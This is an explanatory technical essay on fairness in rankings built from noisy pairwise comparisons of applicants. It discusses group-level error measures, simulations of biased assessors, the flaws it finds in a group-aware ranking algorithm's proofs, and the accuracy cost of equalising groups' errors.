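When people compare applicants in pairs, some applicants usually take part in more comparisons than others. An organiser may assign more comparisons to the current leaders because their order matters most. Popular applicants also attract more comparisons without anyone planning it. An applicant who loses early by bad luck then gets fewer chances to recover.

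Ahnert and colleagues tested how this affects two groups. Like *Fair Pairs*, they measure a group's error over every pair that includes at least one of its members:

error of group h = √(sum of (θᵢ − θⱼ)² over misordered pairs / sum of (θᵢ − θⱼ)² over all pairs).

The result is 0 if every such pair is in the right order and 1 if every pair is reversed. Dividing by the sum over all pairs makes groups of different sizes comparable.

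Such a measure does not show which group the mistakes harm. In the four-item example, with the order B, D, A, C, suppose that A and C form one group and B and D the other. Both groups have an error of 0.72, although all the item error falls on A and C. *FARE* (Kuhlman, VanValkenburg and Rundensteiner, 2019) proposes a measure that does show the direction, by counting how often each group is wrongly ranked ahead in pairs with one member from each group. B and D are wrongly ahead in three of the four mixed pairs, and A and C in none. Both measures require the correct ranking, so they suit simulations better than real hiring.

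#### The simulations

Ahnert and colleagues simulated 400 people in two groups of 200. Both groups had the same distribution of true scores, but assessors perceived members of the "unprivileged" group as weaker than they were. On average, the stronger person in a pair won 75% of the time, and a privileged person beat an unprivileged one 75% of the time. In each of a simulation's 500 rounds, the researchers chose 80 people, paired them at random and drew the winners from the Bradley–Terry rule, so the average person took part in 100 comparisons.

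There were three ways to choose the 80 people:

- *Random sampling* gave everyone the same chance.
- *Oversampling* took three-quarters of them from the unprivileged group.
- *Rank-based sampling* favoured people who were near the top of the ranking so far.

In these simulations, random sampling and oversampling hardly affected the gap between the groups' errors. Rank-based sampling added to the unprivileged group's existing disadvantage by making its ranks less accurate. This method concentrates comparisons on the leaders, and the bias kept the group's members away from the top, so they took part in fewer comparisons. Without the bias, the two groups would have been equally common among the leaders, so the method would probably not have favoured either.

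The method used to turn comparisons into a ranking also mattered. David's Score adds up a person's wins and losses and adjusts for the strength of their opponents. RankCentrality follows a random walk from losers to winners and ranks people by how often the walk visits them. GNNRank uses a neural network that places people with similar results near each other. None of these three methods uses group membership, and GNNRank performed best of the three under rank-based sampling. Fairness-Aware PageRank uses group membership to divide the total ranking weight equally between the groups. It kept the gap in errors between groups small under all three kinds of sampling and had the lowest overall error of the four methods, although it placed slightly too many unprivileged people near the top.

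Correcting the finished ranking had mixed results. Applying FA\*IR, the minimum-share rule, to GNNRank's ranking gave the lowest overall error of any combination. But it did not close the accuracy gap that rank-based sampling had caused, and Ahnert and colleagues conclude that the combination tends to widen such gaps. Another method, EPIRA, made the groups more equally visible near the top but did not improve accuracy for either group. Oversampling with RankCentrality also seemed to make the groups equally visible, but only because it pushed unprivileged people to both ends of the ranking. The effect faded as the number of comparisons grew.

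#### Judging ages from photographs

Ahnert and colleagues also used a real dataset in which crowdworkers picked who looked older in pairs of faces. After correcting the age and gender labels, they kept 4,806 images, with equal numbers of women and men at every age. The correct ranking was by actual age. The older person won 81.6% of comparisons, and men won 62.7%, which suggests that the crowdworkers tended to see women as younger than men of the same age.

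David's Score, RankCentrality and GNNRank placed too many men near the top and ranked women less accurately. Fairness-Aware PageRank, the best single method in the simulations, did worse than the others here, both overall and for women. Ahnert and colleagues attribute this partly to the weaker bias, which left less for the method to correct. GNNRank also lost its advantage, probably because the crowdworkers compared each pair only once. No method was best in both settings, so an organiser would need to know roughly how strong the bias is before choosing one.

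The main experiments used groups of equal size. The proportional and equal-total targets then require the same division of errors, so the experiments cannot show which target a method comes closer to. An appendix varies the group sizes, but only for RankCentrality with oversampling. When the unprivileged group made up less than 45% or more than 55% of the population, only extreme sampling rates offset the bias. Ahnert and colleagues leave testing other methods on unequal groups to future work.

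### Bias that more evaluations do not remove

If assessors mark a whole group down by an amount b on average, averaging m ratings gives a typical squared error of b² + σ²/m. More ratings reduce only the second term. With b equal to 0.5 and σ equal to 1, going from one rating to sixteen reduces the squared error from 1.25 to about 0.31, but no number of ratings can bring it below 0.25.

More ratings can make the outcome less fair. Suppose two applicants are equally good, but assessors mark one of them down by 0.5. The marked-down applicant ranks lower 64% of the time with one rating each, 76% with four, and 92% with sixteen. Averaging more ratings reduces the noise that sometimes puts this applicant ahead, but it doesn't reduce the bias.

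Biased records may also matter more than a shortage of data for models that learn from past decisions. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered the training data for classification models in controlled ways and tested the models on unaltered data. They used five tabular datasets and two of medical images. In some versions they removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group, and in others they changed some of the group's good outcomes to bad ones to imitate biased records. Removing people caused less discrimination than the literature had led them to expect. Biased records were more harmful, particularly if other information about a person revealed their group.

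An employer who finds a gap should therefore try to find the cause before paying for more evaluations. Extra ratings help if the ratings are noisy, but if they are biased, the employer needs different assessors, a different test, or an assumption about the groups' true scores. Fairness-Aware PageRank relies on such an assumption, which Ahnert and colleagues' data satisfied by design.

### Measuring errors without true scores

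The methods above compare a ranking with the correct one, which an employer does not have. Three kinds of evidence can partly replace it.

The employer can take a random sample from each group and have it rated again by assessors who do not know the first result. If the two ratings are independent and equally noisy, their difference has a variance of 2σ², so half the average squared difference estimates the noise variance σ². If the estimate is 1 for a sample of 100 applicants, the true value probably lies between about 0.8 and 1.35, so the employer could easily distinguish groups with variances of 0.25 and 1. With a sample of ten, the range would be about 0.5 to 3. The sample must be random because applicants whom someone has chosen for a second look are often unusual.

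If every applicant already has several ratings, the employer does not need to collect new ones. The employer can split each applicant's ratings at random into two halves, average each half and compute the correlation r between the two sets of averages within each group. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of the full average is 2r/(1 + r). In the example with noise variances of 0.25 and 1, the halves would have correlations of 0.67 in A and 0.33 in B. The reliabilities are then 0.8 and 0.5, which are the factors by which the employer should shrink the estimates.

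The correlation between halves will also be low if a group's members are all about equally good, even when the assessors rate them as precisely as they rate everyone else. Neither repeated ratings nor split halves can detect a prejudice that all the assessors share, because it affects both ratings in the same way. To look for such prejudice, the employer could submit identical applications under different names or give a sample of applicants a work test that does not depend on the assessors' opinions.

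Later outcomes, such as job performance, provide more independent evidence, but they are missing for people who were turned down. Atif and Giudici describe the same problem in lending, where banks often build their models from accepted applicants because nobody knows whether the rejected ones would have repaid. Performance data can therefore reveal some wrongful inclusions but no wrongful exclusions.

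One remedy is to accept a few rejected applicants at random and see how they do. When wrongful exclusions are rare, the employer must accept many applicants to find one. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants for 100 places, 20 of the 900 rejected applicants deserved a place, so the employer would have to accept 45 at random to find, on average, one who did. Assessing a random sample of rejected applicants much more thoroughly costs less than accepting them, but it brings back the risk of shared prejudice. Later outcomes can be biased too, for example if a manager who undervalues group B also writes the performance reviews.

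### Small groups and uncertain gaps

Even an employer who knew exactly who deserved a place might be unable to tell whether one group was more likely to be wrongly excluded. Suppose an audit finds the same exclusions as in the earlier example, 16 of 90 deserving A applicants (18%) and 4 of 10 deserving B applicants (40%). The 95% confidence interval for the underlying exclusion rate runs from about 10% to 27% for A and from about 12% to 74% for B, so the two intervals overlap.

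Another way to judge the gap is by how often chance alone would produce it. If the 20 exclusions fell at random on the 100 deserving applicants, B would get four or more of them about 11% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck. But this isn't evidence that the risks were equal, since B's deserving applicants could easily have had twice A's risk.

Atif and Giudici use a more general version of this test. They shuffle the group labels thousands of times, keeping the group sizes the same, and check how often the shuffled data show a difference at least as large as the real one. Their simulation shows why a test is useful when groups differ in size. About 90% of 5,000 simulated loan applicants belonged to the majority, and both groups followed the same rules. They then added noise to the minority's predictions, which roughly doubled its average error in one model, from 0.05 to 0.11.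 Their descriptive fairness score wrongly improved, from 0.59 to 0.72. The shuffling test correctly detected a difference only after the noise was added, with a p-value of 0.70 before and 0.0009 after. The same pattern occurred in all four models they tried.

How many people would be enough? *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) applies a general bound to a related problem, estimating how often biased records turn a group's good outcomes into bad ones. To be within ε of the true rate with confidence γ, the required number is

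n = ln(2/(1 − γ)) / (2ε²).

For an accuracy of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the bound requires 184 people who truly deserved a good outcome. It is conservative because it holds for any true rate. Still, if only 5% of B's applicants deserve a place, finding 184 deserving ones would take almost 3,700 applicants. An employer with ten deserving B applicants a year would need more than 18 years of data, by which time the assessors and the jobs would have changed.

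Ferrara's (2026) thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, recommends adapting the test to group size, and uses a standard large-sample test for large groups and Bayesian methods for small ones. It identifies a "no-power zone", where a group is too small for the data to reveal a given disparity. Reporting that a result falls in this zone is more honest than declaring the process fair because the test found nothing. It would also discourage employers from acting on gaps in tiny groups when those gaps are mostly noise, a risk that grows as they divide people by several characteristics at once.

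### Wrong group labels

All this assumes the employer knows each applicant's group. But applicants may decline to answer, and some organisations guess from names or photographs, sometimes wrongly. Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022), in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, tested how such mistakes affect rankings that aim for equal numbers from each group.

In one simulation, the algorithms chose 25 of 500 items. The labels were wrong for 40% of the items labelled as minority and 10% of those labelled as majority. On a scale where 1 means equal representation, a ranking without any fairness rule scored about 0.75. Three existing fair-ranking methods did worse, scoring at most 0.68 when their limits on representation were strict. Mehrotra and Vishnoi's method scored about 0.81 while keeping at least 98% of the maximum usefulness. It uses the probability that an item belongs to each group,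 rather than assigning the item to its most likely group, and limits the expected number from each group at every point in the list.

The damage depended on the data. In a test with 3,251 chess players, where the researchers guessed gender and race from names, all the fair-ranking methods did better than using no rule, and the new method again did best. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) found a similar weakness in models that predict numbers. Methods that treated guessed groups as certain did not make the predictions meaningfully fairer.

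Wrong labels also usually make a gap look smaller in an audit. Suppose 20% of deserving applicants in A and 40% in B are excluded, and the labels have the same error rates as in the simulation. The applicants labelled B are then 60% B and 40% A, so their exclusion rate is 32%. The rate for those labelled A is 22%. The audit therefore finds a gap of 10 percentage points when the real gap is 20.

If the employer knows these error rates, it can correct the estimate by dividing the observed gap by 1 − 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.5. This also doubles the margin of error, which is already large for small groups. The correction assumes that mislabelled applicants have the same risk as other members of their true group. That is doubtful if the employer infers groups from names, because a B applicant whose name leads it to guess A may also escape the prejudice that other B applicants face. The observed gap would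 then partly reflect how assessors react to names, and dividing it by 0.5 could overstate the gap between the actual groups. The employer could check both the labels and this assumption by asking a sample of applicants to report their own group.

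## Algorithms that control error group by group

An organiser who chooses which comparisons to make can also try to limit each group's error in advance. Gorantla and Ahmadian propose two algorithms for this. One is *group-aware*, meaning it is given each item's group, and the other is group-blind. Both use Beat-the-Pivot, an algorithm by Saha and Gopalan that does not use group information.

### Beat-the-Pivot

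One hundred items form 4,950 pairs. Beat-the-Pivot avoids most of them by comparing every item with the same strong item, the *pivot*, and ranking the items by how often they beat it. The user sets the tolerance ε and the failure probability δ. If assessors compare two items at a time, the steps are:

1. Find a pivot. Start with a random item and compare it with a challenger (16/ε²) ln(4n/δ) times. If the challenger wins more than a fraction 1/2 + ε/4 of these comparisons, it becomes the provisional pivot. Continue until every item has had a turn.
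2. Compare each other item with the final pivot (1024/ε²) ln(8n/δ) times and record the fraction it wins.
3. Put the pivot first and the other items in order of these fractions.

This works because a better item beats the pivot more often under the Bradley–Terry rule. If the pivot's true score is 1.0, an item with a score of 0.9 beats it 47.4% of the time, and an item with a score of 0.8 beats it 44.4% of the time. Saha and Gopalan prove that a score gap of ε changes the win rate by at least ε/8, provided the pivot's score is at least half the best item's. So if every estimated win rate is within ε/16 of the true rate, any two items whose scores differ by more than ε are ranked in the right order.

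Estimating a rate this precisely takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε², and a further logarithmic factor makes it likely that all the estimates are accurate at once. The algorithm therefore needs on the order of (n/ε²) log(n/δ) comparisons in total, which matches the worst-case minimum given earlier for algorithms that treat items alike regardless of their labels.

The constants are large. For 100 items with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the second step alone takes about 990,000 comparisons per item, or 98 million in total. Ordering just the items at 0.9 and 0.8 correctly 95% of the time would take about 1,600 comparisons of each with the pivot. The margin in the proof is large because it covers every possible set of scores, so these numbers are more useful for comparing methods than for planning a recruitment round.

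Saha and Gopalan prove that showing assessors more than two items at a time does not reduce the number of rounds by more than a constant factor if assessors only name the best item in each set. If they instead rank the top m items in each set, the number falls by a factor of m. Asking an expert to rank the best five of ten CVs, rather than just pick the best one, therefore takes about a fifth as many rounds, although each round presumably takes longer.

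The method depends heavily on the Bradley–Terry rule because it never compares most pairs directly. If assessors use different criteria for different pairs, an item's results against the pivot may be weak evidence of how it compares with a third item. The pivot also belongs to one of the groups, so if assessors find it harder to compare people from different groups, estimates will be more accurate for the pivot's own group. The model excludes this possibility.

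### Tolerances for groups of 80 and 20

Beat-the-Pivot limits the largest item error, whereas Gorantla and Ahmadian's nested norm can add up errors across many items. Their group-blind method therefore runs Beat-the-Pivot once with a tighter tolerance:

τ = ε / n^max(1/p, 1/q).

With 100 items and p = q = 1, the tolerance is ε/100. If no item's error exceeds that, the total error cannot exceed ε.

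The group-aware method first sets a limit on each group's error and then converts it into a tolerance for each item in the group:

εₕ = ε × (nₕ/(φₕγ))^(1/q)

τₕ = (εₕ/2) × (2/nₕ)^(1/p).

Here γ (gamma) is the number of groups. For a group A of 80 items and a group B of 20, with p = q = 1, the formulas give:

| Weights | Limit on A's total | Limit on B's total | Tolerance per A item | Tolerance per B item |
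|---|---|---|---|---|
| φₕ = 1 | 40ε | 10ε | ε/2 | ε/2 |
| φₕ = nₕ | ε/2 | ε/2 | ε/160 | ε/40 |

With φₕ = 1, the limits on the totals are proportional to group size, so every item has the same tolerance. With φₕ = nₕ, both groups have the same limit on their total. Group A has four times as many items as the other group, so its tolerance per item must be a quarter as large.

As before, these are only upper limits, so the actual errors need not be proportional or equal.

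### Merging the lists

The group-aware method runs Beat-the-Pivot separately on each group to produce one ranked list per group. It then merges the lists two at a time until one remains. In an ordinary merge, the algorithm compares the front items of two lists, moves the winner to the combined list, and then compares the loser with the next item from the winner's list.

Gorantla and Ahmadian's printed pseudocode removes both front items but adds only one to the combined list. Merging lists of 80 and 20 this way would lose 20 items. The pseudocode also uses the group limits εₕ as the tolerance for these comparisons, when it should use the item tolerances τₕ. In the example with φₕ = 1, the merge would run with a tolerance of 10ε. If ε were 0.1, that tolerance would be 1, which allows any order. The rest of this section follows the proof, which assumes an ordinary merge and the smaller of the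 two item tolerances.

The proof also wrongly assumes that the algorithm directly compares every two items from different groups, when a merge skips most of these pairs. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and group A's list contains an item at 0.70 followed by one at 0.79, a permissible mistake. Group B's list has a single item, at 0.61. The merge compares it with the A item at 0.70 and may put the B item first, because that gap is also below 0.1. The final order is 0.61, 0.70, 0.79. The item at 0.79 now ranks below the one at 0.61, an error of 0.18, although neither mistake exceeded 0.1.

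Errors can therefore build up as the algorithm merges more lists. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues, 2017) addresses the same problem in a sorting algorithm that starts from single items. The argument is the same, although the paper measures error in win probability instead of true score. Each merge can add at most one comparison tolerance to the largest error in the two lists, so the algorithm divides the tolerance by log n, the number of merging rounds.

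For γ groups, the equivalent repair is to divide τₕ by one plus the number of merging rounds (log₂ γ rounds when γ is a power of two). Two groups then need half the tolerance and four times as many comparisons, and eight groups need sixteen times as many. Without the repair, the final value with two groups and p = q = 1 could be as high as 2ε. With a large p, the factor of one half in the formula for τₕ leaves enough room for one merge, but at p = 1 it leaves none. The final value exceeds the target only if the mistakes coincide, so many rankings would still meet the target, but the proof does not guarantee it.

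### What the theorems prove

Gorantla and Ahmadian's Theorem 2 concerns group-blind algorithms. It states that some sets of items require at least on the order of

n^(1 + max(2/p, 2/q)) / ε²

comparisons, and that their method needs at most this many times log(n/δ). With p = q = 1, the number of comparisons grows with n³. Doubling the number of items therefore requires at least eight times as many comparisons.

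The hard case in the proof shows why the number of comparisons grows so fast. A quarter of the items are slightly better than another quarter, which are slightly better than the remaining half. If one item from the bottom half is ranked too high, it can overtake a quarter of all the items and cause an error for each of them. When p = 1, the algorithm has to detect score gaps of about 4ε/n to keep these errors from adding up to more than ε. Detecting a gap that small takes on the order of n²/ε² comparisons for each of the n items.

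This lower bound leaves out the factor log(n/δ), so it does not show how the work required depends on the failure probability. It also describes the worst case, and a pool of applicants whose qualities differ widely could be much easier to rank.

According to Theorem 3, the group-aware method needs at most on the order of

(Σ nₕ^(1+2/p)/εₕ² + n × n_g^(2/p) × log γ/ε_g²) × log(n/δ)

comparisons. The sum covers ranking each group separately, and the second term covers merging. Group g is the one with the tightest item tolerance. Because the proof overlooks the errors that build up during merging, the method needs up to (1 + log₂ γ)² times as many comparisons to guarantee the result at p = 1.

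Theorem 4 gives a lower bound on the order of Σ nₕ^(1+2/p)/εₕ², which matches the number of comparisons needed to rank the groups separately, except for the logarithmic factor. The bound applies only to algorithms that never compare items from different groups. This excludes Gorantla and Ahmadian's own method, whose merging step requires such comparisons. Without cross-group comparisons, no algorithm can guarantee a good overall ranking, because halving every true score in group B would leave the odds within B unchanged but could move many B items below A items. The theorem therefore covers only one part of the task. Gorantla and Ahmadian acknowledge the restriction and leave a bound for all group-aware algorithms as an open question.

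### Do group labels reduce the number of comparisons?

The theorems seem to show that group labels greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. With groups of 80 and 20, p = q = 1 and φₕ = 1, the group-blind method uses a tolerance of ε/100, while the group-aware method, which ranks the two groups separately, uses ε/2. The number of comparisons grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so the group-blind method needs 2,500 times as many.

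But this happens only because the group-blind tolerance has to work for any set of groups and any permitted weights. An organiser who has already chosen φₕ = 1 can use a looser one. Suppose that p = q and that every item error is below a common tolerance τ. Group h then contributes at most

(1/nₕ) × nₕτ^q = τ^q

to the formula. There are γ groups, so the formula's value is at most γ^(1/q) × τ. A tolerance of

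τ = ε/γ^(1/q)

therefore meets the target. One run of Beat-the-Pivot on all the items is enough, with about nγ^(2/q)/ε² comparisons times the usual logarithm. That is the same order as ranking the groups separately in the group-aware method, and the single run does not need to merge anything.

This is consistent with Theorem 2, which covers the hardest choice of groups and weights. When q is no larger than p, the hardest case puts each item in its own group, so γ equals n and the two formulas agree. When q is larger than p, the hardest case puts all the items in one group with weight 1, which corresponds to φₕ = nₕ.

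The table compares the three methods for groups of 80 and 20 with p = q = 1. It omits the logarithm and the constants, which are similar for all three, and uses the merge tolerance from the proof without the repair.

| Method | Comparisons with φₕ = 1 | Comparisons with φₕ = nₕ |
|---|---|---|
| Group-blind, general tolerance | 1,000,000/ε² | 1,000,000/ε² |
| Group-aware | 800/ε² | 4,640,000/ε² |
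| Group-blind, tolerance chosen for the weights | 400/ε² | 1,000,000/ε² |

The group-blind method with a suitable tolerance has the lowest figures in both columns. With φₕ = nₕ, the group-aware method is even worse than the general group-blind one, because it uses a tolerance of ε/160 for A's items when ε/100 for all items would be enough. Repairing the merge would quadruple the group-aware figures.

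For other values of p and q, the common tolerance is ε divided by (Σ φₕ × nₕ^(q/p − 1))^(1/q). Computing it requires the group sizes but not any individual's group, so an employer could use totals from anonymous monitoring forms. If p = 1 and the weights are corrected so that each group's weight is its share of all items, a common tolerance of ε is enough for any q, because an average of per-member errors cannot exceed the largest item error.

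Giving the groups different tolerances could still reduce the number of evaluations slightly. With φₕ = 1 and p = q = 1, ranking the two groups separately takes the fewest evaluations when each tolerance is proportional to the cube root of the group's size. For groups of 80 and 20, this reduces the number from 400/ε² to about 346/ε², or 13%. But the permitted error is then 59% larger for an A item than for a B item, which moves away from the proportional target. Group labels could be more useful if evaluations of one group were noisier, since that group could then receive a larger share of a fixed number of evaluations.

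### The experiments

Gorantla and Ahmadian tested both methods on data from COMPAS, the American tool for predicting rearrest, and on German Credit, a dataset of people with creditworthiness scores. They divided the COMPAS data by race or gender and the German data by age. They treated the recorded scores as true scores and simulated the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry rule. They plotted the mean and standard deviation of 20 runs. They also used artificial scores with four patterns, including a steady decline and a stepwise decline.

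In the reported experiments, the group-aware method almost always needed fewer comparisons to reach the same overall error. The difference was large for small p and q and almost disappeared for large values. In the plots of errors by group, which use p = q = 1 and the 25 highest-scoring items, the group-aware method reached a given error with about the same number of comparisons or fewer for every group, and the advantage was clearest for minorities.

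The minority groups in these plots are very small. The top 25 in the COMPAS data include 22 people from one race group and three from the other, or 23 and two when split by gender. The top 25 in the German data include 19, four and two people from the three age groups. In a group of two, a single mistake can determine the average. The results are shown as curves, with no table of errors, so it is hard to judge how close any ranking came to the proportional target.

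Beat-the-Pivot compares every item with the pivot the same number of times, so in a completed run, each of the three minority members gets as many of these comparisons as each of the 22 others. This does not fit Gorantla and Ahmadian's explanation that minorities benefit because a group-blind algorithm may make very few comparisons involving them. If the run stops early, some items will have had all their comparisons and others none. But if the items come in random order, stopping early affects the same share of each group on average. Chance matters more for a group of three. After the algorithm has dealt with 12 of the 25 items, there is a 12% chance that it has not reached any minority member.

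Another possible explanation is the difference in tolerances. At p = q = 1 with 25 items in two groups, the general group-blind tolerance is ε/25 and the group-aware one is ε/2, so the group-blind method makes about 156 times as many comparisons per item. If both runs stop when the group-aware method has ranked its groups, the group-blind method will have made only its first few comparisons, and its ranking will be poor for both groups. At p = q = 10, the group-blind tolerance is about 0.72ε, which is looser than the group-aware tolerance of ε/2. This would explain why the difference disappears at large values of p and q.

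If each point on the curves is instead a completed run with a different ε, the nominal tolerance does not matter, because the horizontal axis already shows the number of comparisons. The group-aware method might then benefit from using a separate pivot for each group when a group's scores are far below the top. Against a pivot with a score of 1.0, items with scores of 0.2 and 0.1 win 16.7% and 9.1% of the time. Against a pivot with a score of 0.2, they win 50% and 33%, so they are easier to tell apart. The effect should be smaller among the 25 best items if their scores are close together.

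The published experiments compare only the two original methods, so they do not show whether labels help. Testing this would require comparing the group-aware method with the group-blind method run at the common tolerance ε/γ^(1/q). The experiments also do not test the effect of prejudiced assessors, because every simulated comparison follows the true scores. If assessors saw every B item as half as good as it was, the separate ranking of group B would still be in the right order, but the merge would place B's items too low. Gorantla and Ahmadian mention evidence that the COMPAS and German scores are biased. Their experiments therefore measure how well the methods reproduce these scores, which may differ from people's real risk or creditworthiness.

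### A version for top-k lists

An algorithm for a top-k list only has to find which items belong above the cut-off. It could compare each item with one close to the cut-off and stop as soon as it is clear which is better. If the cut-off item has a true score of 0.6, an item at 0.9 beats it 60% of the time, and an item at 0.62 beats it 50.8% of the time. Deciding that the second item is better than the cut-off item takes about 150 times as many comparisons as deciding this for the first. Beat-the-Pivot would use the same number of comparisons for both items, while a top-k algorithm could use most of its comparisons on the second.

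Mohajer and colleagues, whose savings from active ranking came up at the start, distinguish between finding the top k items in order and finding only the set. An employer who will interview all k candidates needs just the set. Other papers study the same problem under different assumptions:

- Chen, Li and Mao (2017), in *A Nearly Instance Optimal Algorithm for Top-k Ranking*, let assessors pick the best item from sets of any size. For every set of true scores, their algorithm comes close to the smallest possible number of comparisons, even compared with algorithms that know the scores but not which item has which. This is stronger than a worst-case guarantee because easy pools automatically cost less.
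- *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020) covers both exact selection and selection within a tolerance.
- For k = 1, Falahatgar and colleagues use a knockout tournament that repeats each match more often in later rounds. It needs on the order of (n/ε²) log(1/δ) comparisons. For 10,000 items and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about a quarter of the one for a full ranking.

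Active methods do not always save this much in practice. *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection* cites a 2013 test on crowdsourced data in which an active algorithm performed almost as well as a passive one with 3% of the comparisons. But *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) found almost no difference in accuracy between active ranking and counting wins on two datasets with budgets of 8 to 256 comparisons. The active method was too conservative and left many pairs undecided. It was also harder to run in parallel, which matters to an employer with several assessors working at once.

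#### What a group guarantee would require

None of these top-k papers limits errors group by group, but an algorithm could partly do so without group labels. If it includes each deserving item with a probability of at least 95%, the expected share of deserving members that it wrongly excludes is at most 5% in every group, though the shares can still differ between groups.

Items close to the cut-off are the problem, because an algorithm with a tolerance may exclude a deserving item if an undeserving item on the list scores within ε of it. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants for 100 places, 40 of the 90 deserving A applicants and all ten deserving B applicants were close to the cut-off. If "close" means within the tolerance, the guarantee covers only the other 50 deserving A applicants, and the algorithm could meet it while leaving out every deserving B applicant.

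A smaller tolerance would protect more applicants, but the resources required would grow quickly. Even if a lottery filled the last places, group B's exclusion rate would be higher than group A's, so an algorithm that equalised the rates would need each applicant's group as input.

The algorithm would also need the number of members of each group who belong in the top k. This number becomes clear only as the ranking becomes accurate, so the algorithm would have to estimate it and adjust the error tolerances along the way.

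*Fair Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Russo and Vannella, 2024) studies the search for a single best option and requires the algorithm to give each option at least a minimum share of the tests. The increase in testing can be modest. For example, if nine of ten options are equally far behind the best and each of the nine must get at least 10% of the tests, the paper's formula implies that the search takes 25% more tests than it would without the rule. A minimum share could prevent the early neglect that harmed the disadvantaged group in Ahnert and colleagues' simulations of rank-based sampling. But it guarantees only a share of the tests, so options that are harder to evaluate can still have larger errors.

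As of December 2026, no published algorithm appears to both select a top-k list from noisy comparisons and guarantee a limit on each group's total error or rate of wrongful exclusion. The closest recent work, a set of experiments by Ahnert and colleagues, does not prove a limit on any group's error. Fairness-Aware PageRank, which did best in their simulations, was originally designed for a different problem. Gorantla and Ahmadian's paper is still listed only as a preprint in the computer science bibliography dblp.

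## The cost in overall accuracy

Equalising the groups' errors can make a ranking less accurate overall. The loss of accuracy depends mainly on how much noisier one group's evaluations are than the other's, and it is zero if they are equally noisy.

The calculations below start with the typical error in an item's estimated score, which is σ/√m for m evaluations with noise σ. They also assume that the groups have the same distribution of true scores, so equal score errors lead to equal item errors. Numbers of evaluations are relative to an average of one per item. At an average of 100 per item, every number of evaluations would be 100 times as large and every error a tenth as large.

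### Equally noisy groups

An extra evaluation reduces an item's error less if the item already has many. With σ equal to 1, a fifth evaluation lowers an item's error from 0.5 to 0.447. Taking one away from an item with nine raises its error from 0.333 to 0.354. Moving an evaluation from the second item to the first therefore lowers their combined error by about 0.03.

Moving an evaluation from one item to another lowers the total error whenever the first item has at least two more evaluations than the second. The total error for a given budget is therefore lowest when every item is evaluated equally often, which also gives every group the same error per member. Aiming for errors proportional to group size then reaches a given overall error with the fewest evaluations, whatever the sizes of the groups.

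The equal-total target greatly reduces overall accuracy even in this case. If group A holds 80% of the items and group B 20%, equal totals require four times as much error per B item as per A item, so each B item gets a sixteenth as many evaluations. The mean error rises from 1 to 1.44, and bringing it back to 1 would take more than twice as many evaluations.

### Noise of 1 and 2

Now suppose the noise is 1 in group A and 2 in group B, the same ratio as in the earlier selection example. The table compares four ways to divide the same budget.

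| Rule | Evaluations per A item | Evaluations per B item | Error per A item | Error per B item | Mean error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number for every item | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Lowest mean error | 0.89 | 1.42 | 1.06 | 1.68 | 1.18 | 1.46 |
| Lowest mean squared error | 0.83 | 1.67 | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.19 | 1.44 |
| Proportional target | 0.625 | 2.5 | 1.265 | 1.265 | 1.265 | 1.60 |

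Meeting the proportional target uses half of all evaluations on the 20% of items in group B and raises the overall mean error to about 7% above the lowest possible. Because errors shrink with the square root of the number of evaluations, about 15% more evaluations would bring the mean error down to that minimum.

For an employer who now evaluates everyone equally often, moving from the first row to the second lowers the mean error and narrows the gap between the groups. After that, narrowing the gap raises the mean error, but slowly. If the employer stops when B's error is 19% above A's, the mean error is 2.7% above the minimum.

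The mean squared error is the same in the first and last rows because in both it equals the average noise variance across all items, here 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4. Switching from equal numbers of evaluations to equal errors therefore never increases the mean squared error.

With a fixed budget, the worst-group target leads to the same division of evaluations and the same loss of overall accuracy, because if one group had a larger error than the others, moving a few evaluations to it would lower the maximum error.

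### How evaluations should grow with noise

All four rows follow one pattern. Let group h hold a share sₕ of the items, with noise σₕ and mₕ evaluations per item, and consider the division that minimises

Σ sₕ × (σₕ/√mₕ)^q

for a fixed average number of evaluations, Σ sₕmₕ. This is the corrected formula from earlier, with score error in place of item error.

Giving every member of group h a little more evaluation uses budget in proportion to sₕ. It lowers the sum in proportion to sₕ × σₕ^q / mₕ^(q/2 + 1). At the minimum, the reduction per unit of budget must be the same in every group. The shares cancel, which leaves

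mₕ proportional to σₕ^(2q/(q+2)).

| What the employer minimises | q | Power of the noise | Evaluations per B item for each one per A item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same number for every item) | – | 0 | 1 |
| Mean error | 1 | 2/3 | 1.59 |
| Mean squared error | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Largest group error | without limit | 2 | 4 |

Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2025), in *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation*, prove a matching rule for estimating each group's average when q is at least 2. The power of 2/3 lies outside that range, but the derivation above gives it directly.

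The power of 1 is *Neyman allocation*, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 for surveys of a population divided into groups. It samples each group in proportion to its size times its standard deviation, so the number of evaluations per item is proportional to the group's standard deviation. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calculates when to prefer it to sampling in proportion to size, which evaluates every item equally often. Sampling in proportion to size gives the best guarantee that holds whatever the distributions are. Neyman allocation gives a lower variance, but it requires knowing how the noise differs between groups. Evaluating every item equally often is therefore a sensible default until there is evidence about the noise.

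#### When the cost becomes large

The next table keeps the 80:20 split and varies the noise. The last two columns compare the proportional target with the division that has the lowest mean error.

| B's noise relative to A's | Share of evaluations used on B | Increase in mean error | Extra evaluations to offset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 36% | 2% | 4% |
| 2 | 50% | 7% | 15% |
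| 3 | 69% | 20% | 45% |
| 4 | 80% | 34% | 80% |
| 10 | 96% | 101% | 303% |

At a ratio of 1.5, the loss of overall accuracy is too small to be a serious objection. At a ratio of 4, group B uses four-fifths of the budget, and group A's error is twice what it would be if both groups had equal numbers of evaluations. An employer might reasonably refuse this allocation, or first look for a less noisy way to evaluate group B.

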